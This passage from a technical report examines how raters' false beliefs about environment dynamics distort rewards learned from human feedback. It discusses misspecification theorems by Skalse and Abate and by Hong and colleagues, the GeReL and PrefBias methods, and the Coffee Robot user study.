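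This report's notation gives each person one T_H, but the pendulum students seem to have had at least two, one for drawing and another for catching. The beliefs a learner measures in one task may therefore not be the ones that shape the person's feedback in another. With Elfie too, the slip rating and the dragged routes might draw on different knowledge.

Dragging points on a planned route looks more like drawing than like catching. A similar split appears in the belief that heavy objects fall much faster than light ones. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reports that this belief affects people's predictions and their sense of what looks natural, but not the timing of their catches. Raters watch and judge rather than catch, which suggests that their feedback is open to errors in the knowledge people use for judgments, the less accurate of the two kinds. However, none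 of these psychologists asked people to rate an agent. According to the entry on intuitive physics in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, there is no strong consensus on how to explain people's successes and failures together.

More realistic displays often improve people's judgements, but not always, so video-based feedback may still reflect wrong beliefs about the dynamics. Vicovaro and colleagues showed people life-size virtual spheres that appeared to be made of wood or polystyrene, and the apparent weight still strongly affected how people thought the spheres should fall. In *Tangled Physics*, Croom and Firestone (2024) asked people which of two knots would hold better. The knots included the reef knot, which sailors trust, and the grief knot, which looks almost the same but comes apart easily. People failed to judge the knots correctly whether they saw photographs, videos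 or diagrams of how the strands cross.

Their errors were also systematic. In several of the experiments, participants ranked the knots in the wrong order, so pooling their answers would not cancel the error. They could also misjudge a knot's strength even when they identified the differences in how the strands crossed, so a closer camera angle would not fix their ratings of a robot that ties down loads.

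## How large the reward error can become

Designers could tolerate raters with slightly false beliefs about the dynamics if those beliefs always led to only slightly wrong rewards. Two theoretical results on this question appear to conflict. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner that assumes different dynamics from the person is not guaranteed to find a reward with the correct optimal policies. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the learner's model of the person.

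### Rewards that amount to the same thing

Skalse and Abate start from a behavioural model, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The softmax policy for a given T and β is one example. The person behaves according to some model g, and the learner assumes a model f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R for which f(R) = g(R_H), so that its model reproduces what the person does. Under the matched-dynamics assumption, f uses T while g uses T_H. The learner's model is robust if every R it could settle on is equivalent to R_H, whatever R_H happens to be. (The full definition also requires f to find an equivalent reward when f is correct, and to be able to reproduce every policy that g can produce.)

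Many reward functions lead to the same choices, so two rewards can be equivalent without being identical. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, two rewards must have the same best policies, and under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order. Two rewards meet the stronger standard exactly when three kinds of change, in any combination, can turn one into the other.

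The simplest change multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Another change, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 in one room and 0 everywhere else. The agent then gains 4.5 on entering the room and loses 5 on leaving it. If it leaves at the next step, the discounted loss is also 4.5, so the two cancel. If it stays longer, it loses another 0.5 at each extra step, and the discounted sum is still zero. The added rewards cancel in this way under any dynamics.

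Redistribution over next states is different. It raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others, so that the action's average reward stays the same:

Σ T(s′ | s, a) · R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · R₂(s, a, s′), where both sums are over the next states s′.

The reward may now depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. The transition probabilities weight the average over next states, so a change to the reward that is neutral under T_H need not be neutral under T.

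### Two people and two bins

A robot arm can toss a block toward a pair of bins or leave it on the table, and leaving it is worth 0. Ann and Ben both believe that a tossed block is equally likely to land in either bin. In fact, it lands in the left bin nine times in ten.

| | Left bin | Right bin | Believed value of a toss | True value of a toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Ben | −2 | 4 | 1 | −1.4 |

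With β = 1, Ann and Ben each choose the toss 73% of the time. A learner that assumes matched dynamics infers that a toss is worth 1 and has the arm toss for both, which is right for Ann and wrong for Ben. Information about their beliefs would not help the learner tell them apart, because their choices here are the same.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) has an appendix example in which the same thing happens on every square of a grid. The person thinks that an agent aiming right will move right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, but the agent really goes straight. One reward function could give 1 for any rightward move, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves in both. Under the person's model, both functions give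 an average of 1 for aiming right and −1 for aiming left. Under the real dynamics, the first still gives those rewards, but the second gives −1 for aiming right and 1 for aiming left.

### Why any error at all removes the guarantee

The 2023 theorem covers every behavioural model whose policies stay the same when the reward is redistributed under that model's own dynamics. That includes optimal behaviour, the softmax policy and the maximum-entropy policy. If two such models differ in their transition function, neither is robust to the other, even by the weaker standard of having the same best policies. This standard is either met or not, so it doesn't measure how much the best policies differ. Skalse and Abate remark that the best policies will presumably be similar if the dynamics are nearly equal, but they left that case open.

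Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper measures the reward error with a distance that runs from 0 to 1. To compute it, they replace each reward with the smallest one that shaping and redistribution can produce from it, scale the result to length one, and take half the straight-line distance between the two. Rewards that rank all policies alike are 0 apart, and rewards that rank them in opposite orders are 1 apart. Most pairs lie near 0.5, so a guarantee that the distance is at most 0.5 is of little use. Up to a constant factor, the distance also limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst policy. They prove that if the two transition functions differ at all, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible.

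The bin example shows why, with the rewards changed so that Ann values the left bin at 1 and the right bin at −1, and Ben the reverse. Both believe that the bins are equally likely, so they are indifferent to tossing and give the same feedback. If the true chance of the left bin is 51%, a toss is worth 0.02 to Ann and −0.02 to Ben, so they rank the policies in opposite orders and their rewards are 1 apart. The learner receives the same data from both, so it has to return the same reward for both. If that reward is within 0.4 of Ann's, it is at least 0.6 from Ben's.

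The learner would fail even if it knew T_H perfectly, because the person judges under T_H and the agent acts under T. The 2023 paper similarly concludes that a correct model of the person gives no guarantee in a new environment with different dynamics. A learner that knows the person mistakenly fears slipping will stop falsely inferring that they dislike edges, but this ambiguity remains.

The argument also shows how little may be at stake. Ann and Ben disagree about 0.02, and the distance is 1 only because nothing else in their world matters. For two rewards that look equal under a believed probability p_H, the difference in true value is

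(p − p_H) · (d_L − d_R),

where p is the true chance of the left bin, and d_L and d_R are the differences between the two rewards for the left and the right bin. In the table this is 0.4 × (−12) = −4.8, which separates Ann's 3.4 from Ben's −1.4. If the belief were wrong by only one percentage point, the same gap would take a spread of 480 instead of 12. With the rewards in the table and a true chance of 51%, a toss is worth 1.06 to Ann and 0.94 to Ben, so the arm should toss for both.

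A small error in belief can therefore do serious damage only if the person has very strong feelings about outcomes that almost cancel out, or cares about hardly anything else. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. They suggest that excluding such pairs might restore a guarantee, provided the true reward remains a candidate. Defining rewards on states and actions alone may not be enough. It prevents redistribution by itself, but the learner can still add γ times the expected Φ of the next state, minus Φ(s), and that expectation depends on the dynamics.

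Other results in the 2023 paper are more favourable. A learner using the softmax model finds the right best policies whenever the actions the person takes most often in each state are truly the best ones. A false belief that changes how often the person picks an action, but not which one they pick most often, therefore does no harm as long as the agent stays in that environment. On the edge path described earlier, a rater who put the probability of a slip below about 3.6% would still choose the edge. With unlimited data, an error in β does no harm either, because the learner can compensate by rescaling the reward. A learner that assumes the person always acts optimally, however, is not robust to any kind of error.

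### A bound based on behaviour

Hong and colleagues consider a learner that already knows the form of the reward function and has to find a few unknown numbers in it, θ. It picks the θ that makes the person's actions most likely. They compare the person's real policy with the one the learner assumes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the states the person visits. Their main theorem is

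expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · divergence.

The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as θ changes. If c is large, a small change in the reward changes behaviour a lot, so the reward can be inferred precisely from behaviour.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ that minimizes its loss, the average negative log-probability it assigns to the person's actions. At the true θ, this loss exceeds the lowest value any model could reach by exactly the divergence, so it exceeds the learner's own minimum by at most the divergence. If the true θ is at distance d from the learner's θ, its loss is also at least cd²/2 above that minimum, so cd²/2 is at most the divergence.

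For a false belief about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence in turn:

divergence ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)².

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest sum of absolute differences between the believed and true next-state probabilities. The squared reward error therefore grows at most in proportion to Δ.

The bound is so loose that its numerical value is nearly useless. The simulated grids have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, so the bound is 75,000 times Δ. A belief that is wrong by one percentage point has a Δ of 0.02, which gives a bound of 1,500. For comparison, if a person always takes some action and a model gives that action a 50% chance, the divergence is only about 0.7. The corollary does establish that the worst case improves as the belief gets closer to the truth.

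The theorem also requires that exactly one θ fits the person's behaviour best and that c is positive. Hong and colleagues argue that the second condition is natural, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But they also give a three-by-three grid where it fails, because going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. As they state it, the condition must hold in every state. This is demanding, because the person's choice gives no information about the reward in a state where all actions are equally good. The unlimited-data argument above needs the condition to hold only on average over the states the person visits.

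Without these conditions, the squared error can be more than half the largest possible, even when the person's policy is arbitrarily close to the learner's model of it. Hong and colleagues show this for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, by constructing a person whose behaviour differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the exact actions in the data. They consider this too contrived to happen in practice, and a false belief about slipperiness would not change behaviour in this way.

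### Simulated overconfidence and ten human pilots

Hong and colleagues' simulations of the overconfident person who heads past lava give a better idea of ordinary cases. The learner had to infer only the reward for the distant goal. The simulations used three layouts that differed in where the smaller, safer reward lay, and computed the learner's estimate exactly instead of sampling demonstrations. The reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between policies, which in turn grew less than proportionally with the error in the person's belief.

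In one layout, the reward error rose much faster with the error in belief than it did in the others, but the person's behaviour also changed faster there. The divergence between policies was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the error in belief. This fits the earlier point that a false belief causes reward error by changing the person's choices.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from a simulated pilot who misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft sideways. The researchers then collected flights from ten people, who tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough across. They trained a policy to imitate these people and gave the learner a model of the pilot that mixed this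 policy with near-perfect play. The learner located the pad more accurately as the imitation policy's share of the mix increased. This is the most realistic test of the bound, but it was still an easy one, because the reward had only one unknown and the improved model came from the same people's behaviour in a task whose goal the researchers already knew.

### How both results can be true

Requiring c to be positive rules out the case of Ann and Ben. If two rewards produce the same policy, the learner's loss is the same for both, so it can't curve upward from a single lowest point. Hong and colleagues assume that such ties don't occur, because they consider them a separate problem from errors in the human model. Skalse and Abate's proof depends on these ties.

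Suppose the learner knows that the right bin is worth −2, which rules out Ben's reward, and only has to find the value of the left bin, x. Ann's behaviour shows that she values a toss at 1. If the true chance of the left bin is 51%, a learner that assumes matched dynamics solves 0.51x − 0.98 = 1 and gets 3.88 instead of 4. If the true chance is 90%, it gets 1.33. As Hong and colleagues predict, a small error in the belief gives a small error in the reward and a large one gives a large error, but this is no longer guaranteed when the values of both bins are unknown.

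The papers also measure reward error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny for two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders, such as a very small reward and its negative. Their own distance can overstate how much an error matters in practice, since it counts the 0.02 difference between Ann and Ben as total disagreement.

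Which result applies depends mostly on how flexible the reward function is. The result from Hong and colleagues is somewhat reassuring for a designer who has to find only a few weights and has reason to think the raters' beliefs are roughly right. A neural network that can give any reward to any transition allows many more ties, and its designer would find it hard to check whether c is positive.

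### Modelling the error instead of calling it noise

The bound implies that a better model of the person should give a better reward. The simplest improvement is to fit β to the person, but this did not help with an optimist in the simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The learner first watched the simulated person pursue four rewards that it already knew and chose the β that fitted best. It then inferred a new reward from five more pieces of feedback. The agent's losses grew as the person's bias toward either optimism or pessimism grew.

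The fitted β failed partly because the best value for this person varied from one reward to another, so the calibration didn't carry over. This may be partly because an optimist's T_H depends on which outcomes they like, and someone with a fixed false belief might be easier to calibrate. A worse problem at the strongest settings was that no candidate reward, combined with the softmax model, came close to matching the person's behaviour. All the candidates missed by about the same amount, so the learner could not tell which was the true one. Even a good fit would not have reliably shown that the learner could identify the reward, because some very short-sighted simulated people fitted the softmax model almost perfectly and the learner still could not identify their rewards.

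These results show that β can matter, although Skalse and Abate prove that an error in it is harmless. The simulations used rewards of a fixed length, so the learner could not compensate by rescaling, and it had very little data. In that situation the paper recommends erring toward a low β. When the person picks a worse option, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises, so a high β makes the learner overconfident. A low β limits the effect of each mistake, though repeated mistakes still add up.

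In a small study, seven people gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls, and fitting β improved the rewards learned from those demonstrations. The participants' errors could have come from slips of the hand, false beliefs about the controls, or both, and the study did not distinguish these causes.

Modelling the bias itself can help much more. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that knows which kind of irrationality a person has can infer the reward better from that person than from a perfectly rational one. For example, someone who knows the ground is firm will walk beside a drop however much they would hate to fall, so the learner can't infer the penalty for falling from their route. Someone who wrongly expects to slip keeps away only if the penalty is large enough, so a learner that knows about this false belief can infer something about the penalty from their route.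 The agent may need that information on ground that really is slippery. The learner can only make this inference if it knows T_H.

### When the person's model is not the wrong one

Several papers on "mismatched" or "inexact" dynamics are not about misinformed raters, although they sound as if they were. Skalse and Abate point to Viano and colleagues (2021), who studied misspecified dynamics in inverse reinforcement learning and proposed an algorithm that reduces the damage. In that work, the expert demonstrates the task under one set of dynamics and the learner must train under another, but the expert is not mistaken about anything.

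Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner whose own model of the dynamics is wrong. It learns from preference comparisons but can't see the full state, like a chatbot that sees a user's messages but not their intentions. At each step, it estimates the hidden state from its observations, using dynamics learned from data, and this adds a new error to the estimate.

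Zolnouri and Cayci prove that these errors need not pile up. After any number of steps, the expected error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the bound for a single step, provided that

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

The number κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap between the observations that two states produce. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, α is 0.5 and the error at most doubles. The condition requires an environment whose next state depends only weakly on its current state. On firm ground, where moving right from two different squares leads to two different squares, κ_P is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

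The resulting bound on the reward error has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and vanishes as people supply more. The second comes from the learner's wrong dynamics and remains however many comparisons it collects. The third is a bias from a correction that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons cover some features poorly. Better data about the environment would reduce the second part, since the learner can check its own model against what happens. It cannot check T_H directly and can only infer it from what the person does.

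## Inferring the reward and the belief together from ratings

Gong and Zhang built GeReL, an algorithm for generalized reward learning. The robot generates random trajectories for the person to rate, and GeReL looks for combinations of a reward and a belief under which the person would have given those ratings.

### From a reward and a belief to a rating

The reward in GeReL is a weighted sum of features:

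R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The designer picks the features φ in advance. For example, one feature might be 1 when the robot is wet and 0 when it is dry, and its weight w would be how much the person likes or dislikes the robot being wet. GeReL represents uncertainty about the weights with a Gaussian distribution. The designer fixes the distribution's spread, and GeReL learns its mean, μ.

The belief is a table with one probability distribution over next states for every state and action. These distributions are unknown, so GeReL keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability distributions, for each one. The parameters of a Dirichlet work like counts. If a step beside the hole can end on the next square or in the hole, parameters of 8 and 2 mean that the person probably puts the chance of a fall near 20%. Parameters of 80 and 20 give the same estimate with much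 less uncertainty about what the person believes.

A candidate reward and a candidate belief together determine the softmax policy that the person would expect from the robot. GeReL predicts the rating from the probabilities this policy gives to the actions the robot took:

predicted rating = top rating × [π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n)

The nth root turns the product into a geometric mean, so a long trajectory doesn't get a low rating just for being long.

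Suppose a robot takes two actions and the top rating is 5. If the person misunderstands what the second action does, and the policy they expect gives the actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the geometric mean is √0.16 = 0.4 and the predicted rating is 2. If the reward is the same but the person understands the second action, and the expected policy gives it a probability of 0.8 too, the predicted rating rises to 4. Gong and Zhang assume that real ratings scatter around the prediction with a known variance. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a real rating of 2 is about 3,000 times more probable if the person misunderstands the action than if they understand it. The same rating could also come from someone who understands both actions but wants the robot to go somewhere else, so GeReL has to infer the reward and the belief together.

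### Variational inference

Bayes' rule gives the posterior over rewards and beliefs up to a constant. To find the constant, GeReL would have to add up the probability of the ratings over every possible pair of reward and belief, and solve a planning problem for each pair. Variational inference avoids this sum by searching a simple family of distributions for the member, q, that is closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

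The search can't measure that divergence directly, because the posterior is unknown. Instead it maximizes the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. If x is the data and z the unknowns, then

ELBO = average of [log p(x, z) − log q(z)], with z drawn from q.

The ELBO and the divergence add up to log p(x), the log-probability of the data. That sum doesn't depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount.

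For example, suppose there are two explanations, A and B, whose joint probabilities with the data are 0.06 and 0.02. The posterior is then 75% for A and 25% for B. A q that gives each explanation 50% has an ELBO of −2.67. A q that matches the posterior has an ELBO of −2.53, which is the logarithm of 0.08 and the highest value possible.

In GeReL, q consists of the Gaussian for the weights and the Dirichlets for the belief, and the search adjusts their parameters. It needs to know in which direction to move each parameter. Ranganath, Gerrish and Blei (2014), in *Black Box Variational Inference*, showed how to estimate this direction, the gradient, by sampling:

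gradient of the ELBO = average of [gradient of log q(z)] × [log p(x, z) − log q(z)], with z drawn from q.

This method is convenient for a model that contains a planner because it doesn't need the derivative of the person's planning. The model only has to return how probable the ratings are for a sampled reward and belief. However, *A Tutorial on Parametric Variational Inference* (2023) warns that the variance of this gradient estimate is often too high for it to be useful in practice. According to *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022), researchers now often use the reparametrization trick, which has lower variance, but in GeReL that would mean differentiating through the planning step.

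### One iteration

Suppose GeReL currently estimates a weight of 1 for some feature, with a spread of 1, and draws two samples from q, though a real run would use more. The weight is 2 in the first sample and 0 in the second, and each sample also includes a complete table of believed transitions.

For each sample, GeReL solves the planning problem to get the policy the person would expect, predicts a rating for every trajectory and compares the predictions with the real ratings. The comparison gives the second bracket in the formula. Suppose this is −100 for the first sample and −102 for the second, so the first explains the ratings slightly better. The gradient of log q for a Gaussian mean is the sample's distance from the mean divided by the variance, which here is +1 for the first sample and −1 for the second. The two products are −100 and +102, which average to 1, so the mean should go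 up.

The average is sensible, but the individual terms differ so much that an estimate from a few random samples could easily point in the wrong direction. GeReL reduces this noise with a control variate. It subtracts from each term a multiple of the gradient of log q, which averages to zero, so the expected result stays the same. The best multiple is the covariance between the terms and this gradient, divided by the gradient's variance. In the example, that multiple is −101, and the corrected terms are −100 + 101 = 1 and 102 − 101 = 1. This removes all the noise in the example, but some remains in a real problem.

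AdaGrad sets the step size by dividing a base rate by the square root of the sum of the parameter's squared gradients so far. With a base rate of 0.1, the mean moves from 1 to 1.1. If the next gradient is also 1, the second step is 0.07. GeReL updates every Dirichlet parameter the same way, then draws new samples and repeats until the estimates settle.

Every sample requires solving the planning problem again. Rawat and Rust note that one sweep of the standard solution method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That is about 9,600 operations for the 49 squares and four commands in the simulation below, which is trivial, but four trillion for a million states and four actions.

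### Swapped commands on a grid

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL in simulation, on a 7-by-7 grid with a reward of weight 5 and a penalty of weight −5 in separate, randomly chosen corners. The value of every other square depended on how close it was to those two corners. The robot's commands were up, down, left and right. In the "reversed" setting, the simulated person believed that up and down were swapped. In the "rotated" setting, the person believed that up moves the robot left, left moves it up, down moves it right and right moves it down.

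Two learners in the comparison assumed that the person's belief was correct. GeReL− is GeReL with the belief fixed at the true dynamics. MaxEnt-IRL is a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. It can't use ratings, so the researchers gave it demonstrations from the policy the simulated person expected. The remaining learner, SERD, used ratings. It was adapted from the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), which estimates both the reward and the dynamics from demonstrations.

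| | GeReL | SERD variant | GeReL− | MaxEnt-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed: reward | 12.17 | 16.43 | 26.72 | 23.32 |
| Reversed: belief | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reversed: policy | 0.11 | 0.47 | 1.46 | 1.68 |
| Rotated: reward | 12.61 | 17.62 | 23.96 | 28.02 |
| Rotated: belief | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Rotated: policy | 0.23 | 0.63 | 1.43 | 1.55 |

All the numbers are errors, so lower is better. The reward and belief rows give straight-line distances from the truth. The policy rows give the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy the person expected and the policy implied by the learned reward and belief. GeReL− and MaxEnt-IRL have identical belief errors because neither changes the belief, so 0.56 and 0.91 are the distances between the person's belief and the real dynamics. GeReL removed about nine tenths of that distance in both settings.

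The symmetry of the grid explains why the two learners that assumed the person's belief was correct found nearly the opposite of the true reward. Suppose the person wants the robot in the top-left corner and thinks that up and down are swapped. Anywhere below the top row, they expect the robot to use the commands "down" and "left". A learner that uses the commands' true effects infers that the goal is in the bottom-left corner, because "down" and "left" lead there. This mirrored goal predicts the same preferred commands as the person's belief on all 35 squares of the five middle rows, and differs only in the top and bottom rows. In the top row, the person doesn't want "down" because they think it would push the robot into the wall, but it actually leads toward the mirrored goal. In the bottom row, the person wants "down", but it would actually push the robot into the wall. If the penalty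 is in the bottom-left corner, the mirroring swaps it with the reward, and the learned reward is the true one with its signs reversed.

The "rotated" belief is another mirror image, because it swaps up with left and down with right. (A rotation would send up to left, left to down and so on.) It swaps the top-right and bottom-left corners but leaves the other two in place. This belief therefore wouldn't affect a goal in the top-left corner, since the person would still expect to reach it by some mixture of "up" and "left". The large errors in the table suggest that the goal or the penalty was often in one of the swapped corners, but the paper doesn't report the placements.

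Corners also make the simulation a hard case for learners that ignore beliefs. A corner lies in the same direction from almost everywhere, so a goal in the mirrored corner fits almost all the data. But GeReL− and MaxEnt-IRL have policy errors of around 1.5, so their explanations fit the person's expectations badly somewhere. The mismatch is perhaps along the edges or in how strongly the person prefers one command to another. GeReL has to use such mismatches to tell a swapped belief from a mirrored goal.

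The results clearly favour GeReL, but the reward errors of about 12 are hard to interpret. Two rewards that differ only in scale can be far apart on this measure even though they have the same best policies. If the reward learned by GeReL− in the reversed setting were exactly the negative of the true one, the true reward would have a length of 13.4. A learner that assigned zero reward to every square would then have that same error, hardly worse than GeReL's 12.17. Gong and Zhang report that GeReL recovered the right pattern of high and low squares, so much of its error probably comes from the scale.

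The policy rows measure how well a learner recovers what the person expects. A designer needs to know how much true reward an agent trained on each learned reward would collect under the true dynamics, and the paper doesn't report this. The simulated ratings followed the rater model that GeReL assumes, so the experiment tests whether the search works when that model is right.

### The Coffee Robot study

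For a test with people, Gong and Zhang used a task in which a robot buys coffee and takes it to someone in an office. When it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but it may spill the coffee while holding the umbrella. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others saw a robot on wheels. The researchers expected people to judge the robots' abilities by appearance, and set the true dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill.

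They recruited 20 people for each robot through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes or who didn't give the lowest rating to a clip of random actions, included as a check. This left 12 people per robot. Before watching anything, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p-value |
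|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill when the robot uses an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill, when it was actually less likely to, and they also cared more about keeping it dry. They then rated seven demonstrations, which covered rain and sun, trips with and without the umbrella, and spilled and unspilled coffee. Gong's doctoral dissertation (2022), *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, retells the study and gives the number of demonstrations as eight.

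The researchers ran GeReL and GeReL− separately on each person's ratings. GeReL generally inferred that people thought a spill was more likely for the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry, which matched their answers to both questions. GeReL− inferred that people cared more about keeping the mobile robot dry.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the penalty for spilling coffee is 10, and people in both groups rate trips with and without the umbrella equally. Their penalty for a wet robot must then be 10 times what they believe the chance of a spill to be. If they believe that chance is 40% for the humanoid and 20% for the mobile robot, their penalties are 4 for a wet humanoid and 2 for a wet mobile robot. If the real chances are 10% and 50%, a learner that uses them infers penalties of 1 and 5, and wrongly concludes that people mind a wet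 mobile robot more than a wet humanoid.

The study is a useful illustration of GeReL but weak evidence that it recovers what people want. The participants' true rewards are unknown, so the learned rewards can only be compared with one answer on a five-point scale. Two differences between groups point in the right direction, but random guessing would get both directions right one time in four. The paper reports no uncertainty intervals or statistical tests for the learned weights.

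Even the differences in the answers are uncertain. The paper doesn't name the test behind the p-values or report how much the answers varied. With two comparisons, a common correction would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.025, and neither result would pass. The exclusions removed 16 of 40 participants, leaving 12 in each group. With groups this small and different people rating each robot, a few unusual raters could account for much of the difference.

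### Whether people rate this way

GeReL can separate goals from beliefs only if the rating formula is roughly right. If the formula is badly wrong, GeReL could do worse than a learner that ignores the ratings, as happened in simulations by Chan and colleagues when the learner had a wrong model of the person.

The formula is close to a familiar idea. In the softmax model, the logarithm of an action's probability is roughly −β times that action's regret, as long as one action in the state is clearly the best. The predicted rating is therefore approximately

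top rating × exp(−β × average regret per step),

where the person computes the regret from T_H. This means that the formula assumes people rate decisions and not outcomes. If the robot carries coffee and umbrella through the rain, as the person expected it to, and then spills by bad luck, the predicted rating for that step is as high as if nothing had gone wrong. Many people would probably mark the robot down. GeReL would then have to explain the low rating by making the decision itself look bad to the person, for instance by raising the believed chance of a spill or lowering the concern about rain. Since the demonstrations included spills, this could have affected the Coffee Robot results.

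Ties between good actions cause another problem. On open ground, moving up and moving left may be equally good ways to reach a corner. The softmax policy gives each a probability of at most one half, so the formula predicts a rating of at most 2.5 out of 5 for a flawless stretch of walking. A person with no complaints would presumably give 5, and a learner could fit that rating by wrongly inferring that the person preferred the exact route the robot took.

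The formula also predicts a specific score for each trajectory, but people use rating scales differently. Gong and Zhang normalized the ratings to remove these differences between participants. This is sensible, but it also removes some real information, because in their model a person whose ratings are all low expected the robot to behave differently.

### Comparisons and neural networks

Gong's dissertation extends the approach to comparisons between trajectory segments and to continuous movement, where a table of states is impossible. The new method, PrefBias, represents the reward and the belief with two Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. It also replaces the rating formula. The probability that the person picks a segment is now proportional to

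[believed probability of every transition in the segment, multiplied together] × exp(total reward).

Suppose one segment has a reward of 3 and a transition that the person thinks had a 10% chance, while another has a reward of 1 and a transition they think had a 90% chance. The formula gives the segments weights of 2.0 and 2.4, so the person picks the less rewarding one about 55% of the time, compared with 12% under the standard comparison formula. PrefBias thus assumes that people mark down a segment because it surprises them, even when they can see that it went well. That may be true of some raters, but the dissertation doesn't test it on people.

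Unlike the grid experiment, the simulations measure the true reward that the trained agent collects. In one task, the robot can reach its goal through an icy corridor or a sandy one. It handles ice well and gets stuck in sand, but the simulated person thinks that ice is treacherous and sand is mostly fine. PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons without accounting for the person's beliefs, first found a nearly optimal route. As its learned reward came to determine its behavior, its performance fell and it ended up going through the sand. With 800 comparisons, PrefBias took the ice and did as well as an agent trained on the true reward. In a second task, the person wrongly feared that a robot near a pit would fall in. PEBBLE learned to detour around the pit, while PrefBias took the direct route.

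PrefBias also did better than PEBBLE on two simulated walking robots, though its results on one of them varied a lot between runs. On a version of Lunar Lander with a wind that the person didn't know about, neither method performed nearly as well as the agent with the true reward. The preferences and false beliefs in these tests were synthetic. No one appears to have replicated the Coffee Robot study, so the evidence for GeReL from real raters is still limited to 24 people.

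### How much the priors decide

A table of beliefs is very large compared with the feedback available to estimate it. The 7-by-7 grid has 196 combinations of a square and a command, each with a distribution over 49 possible next squares, for a total of 9,604 Dirichlet parameters. The paper doesn't report how many ratings the learners received. The Coffee Robot task has 64 states, defined by six yes-or-no features, so a full table would need 4,096 probabilities for every action. A designer can shrink the table by ruling out impossible transitions or by assuming that an umbrella has the same effect in every room. But GeReL had only seven ratings from each person, and wherever the ratings are uninformative, the estimated belief is the same as the prior.

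Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the solution isn't unique and that learning the transition function makes this worse. They argue that a known impossibility theorem about inferring the preferences of irrational people doesn't apply to their method, because they assume a fixed way of planning. But they still rely on assumptions about the form of the distributions to choose a solution.

GeReL's assumption that the reward and the belief are independent in q keeps the calculation manageable but can hide the ambiguity. Suppose the feedback leaves only two explanations, both equally likely. Either the person has the plain reward and thinks the ledge is slippery, or they dislike the ledge and know it is firm. An independent q can't represent this. If it gave each reward and each belief 50%, it would put a quarter of its probability on people with the plain reward who know the ledge is firm, whom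 the feedback rules out. The closest independent q puts all its probability on one of the two explanations, so GeReL could report near certainty when the evidence is evenly split. Because the designer fixes the spread of the reward weights, that spread can't show this uncertainty either.

Gong tested how the prior for the belief affects PrefBias in a navigation task. PrefBias learned the belief, the reward and the policy better with a prior centred on a model of the true dynamics than with a random prior. Centring the prior this way makes sense for people who are right about most things and wrong about one, but it would help much less with someone who has every command mixed up.

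In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimated a reward and a belief about the dynamics together from demonstrations. Their prior favours beliefs that predict the transitions in the data well, and raising an adjustable parameter, λ, strengthens this preference. A demonstrator may find an action attractive because it leads to a rewarding state or because they are too optimistic about where it leads. The prior limits how much the learner can attribute to optimism.

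They tried three values of λ on a 5-by-5 grid, with 100 demonstrations of an expert walking to the top-right corner. The learned rewards were converted to the probability that each square is the target, so the corner should get 1. With a λ of 0.001, the corner got only 0.21, and the learner gave high rewards to squares far from it. The learned belief also included diagonal moves that don't exist on the grid, most of them toward the goal. The corner got 0.43 with a λ of 0.5 and 0.41 with a λ of 10.

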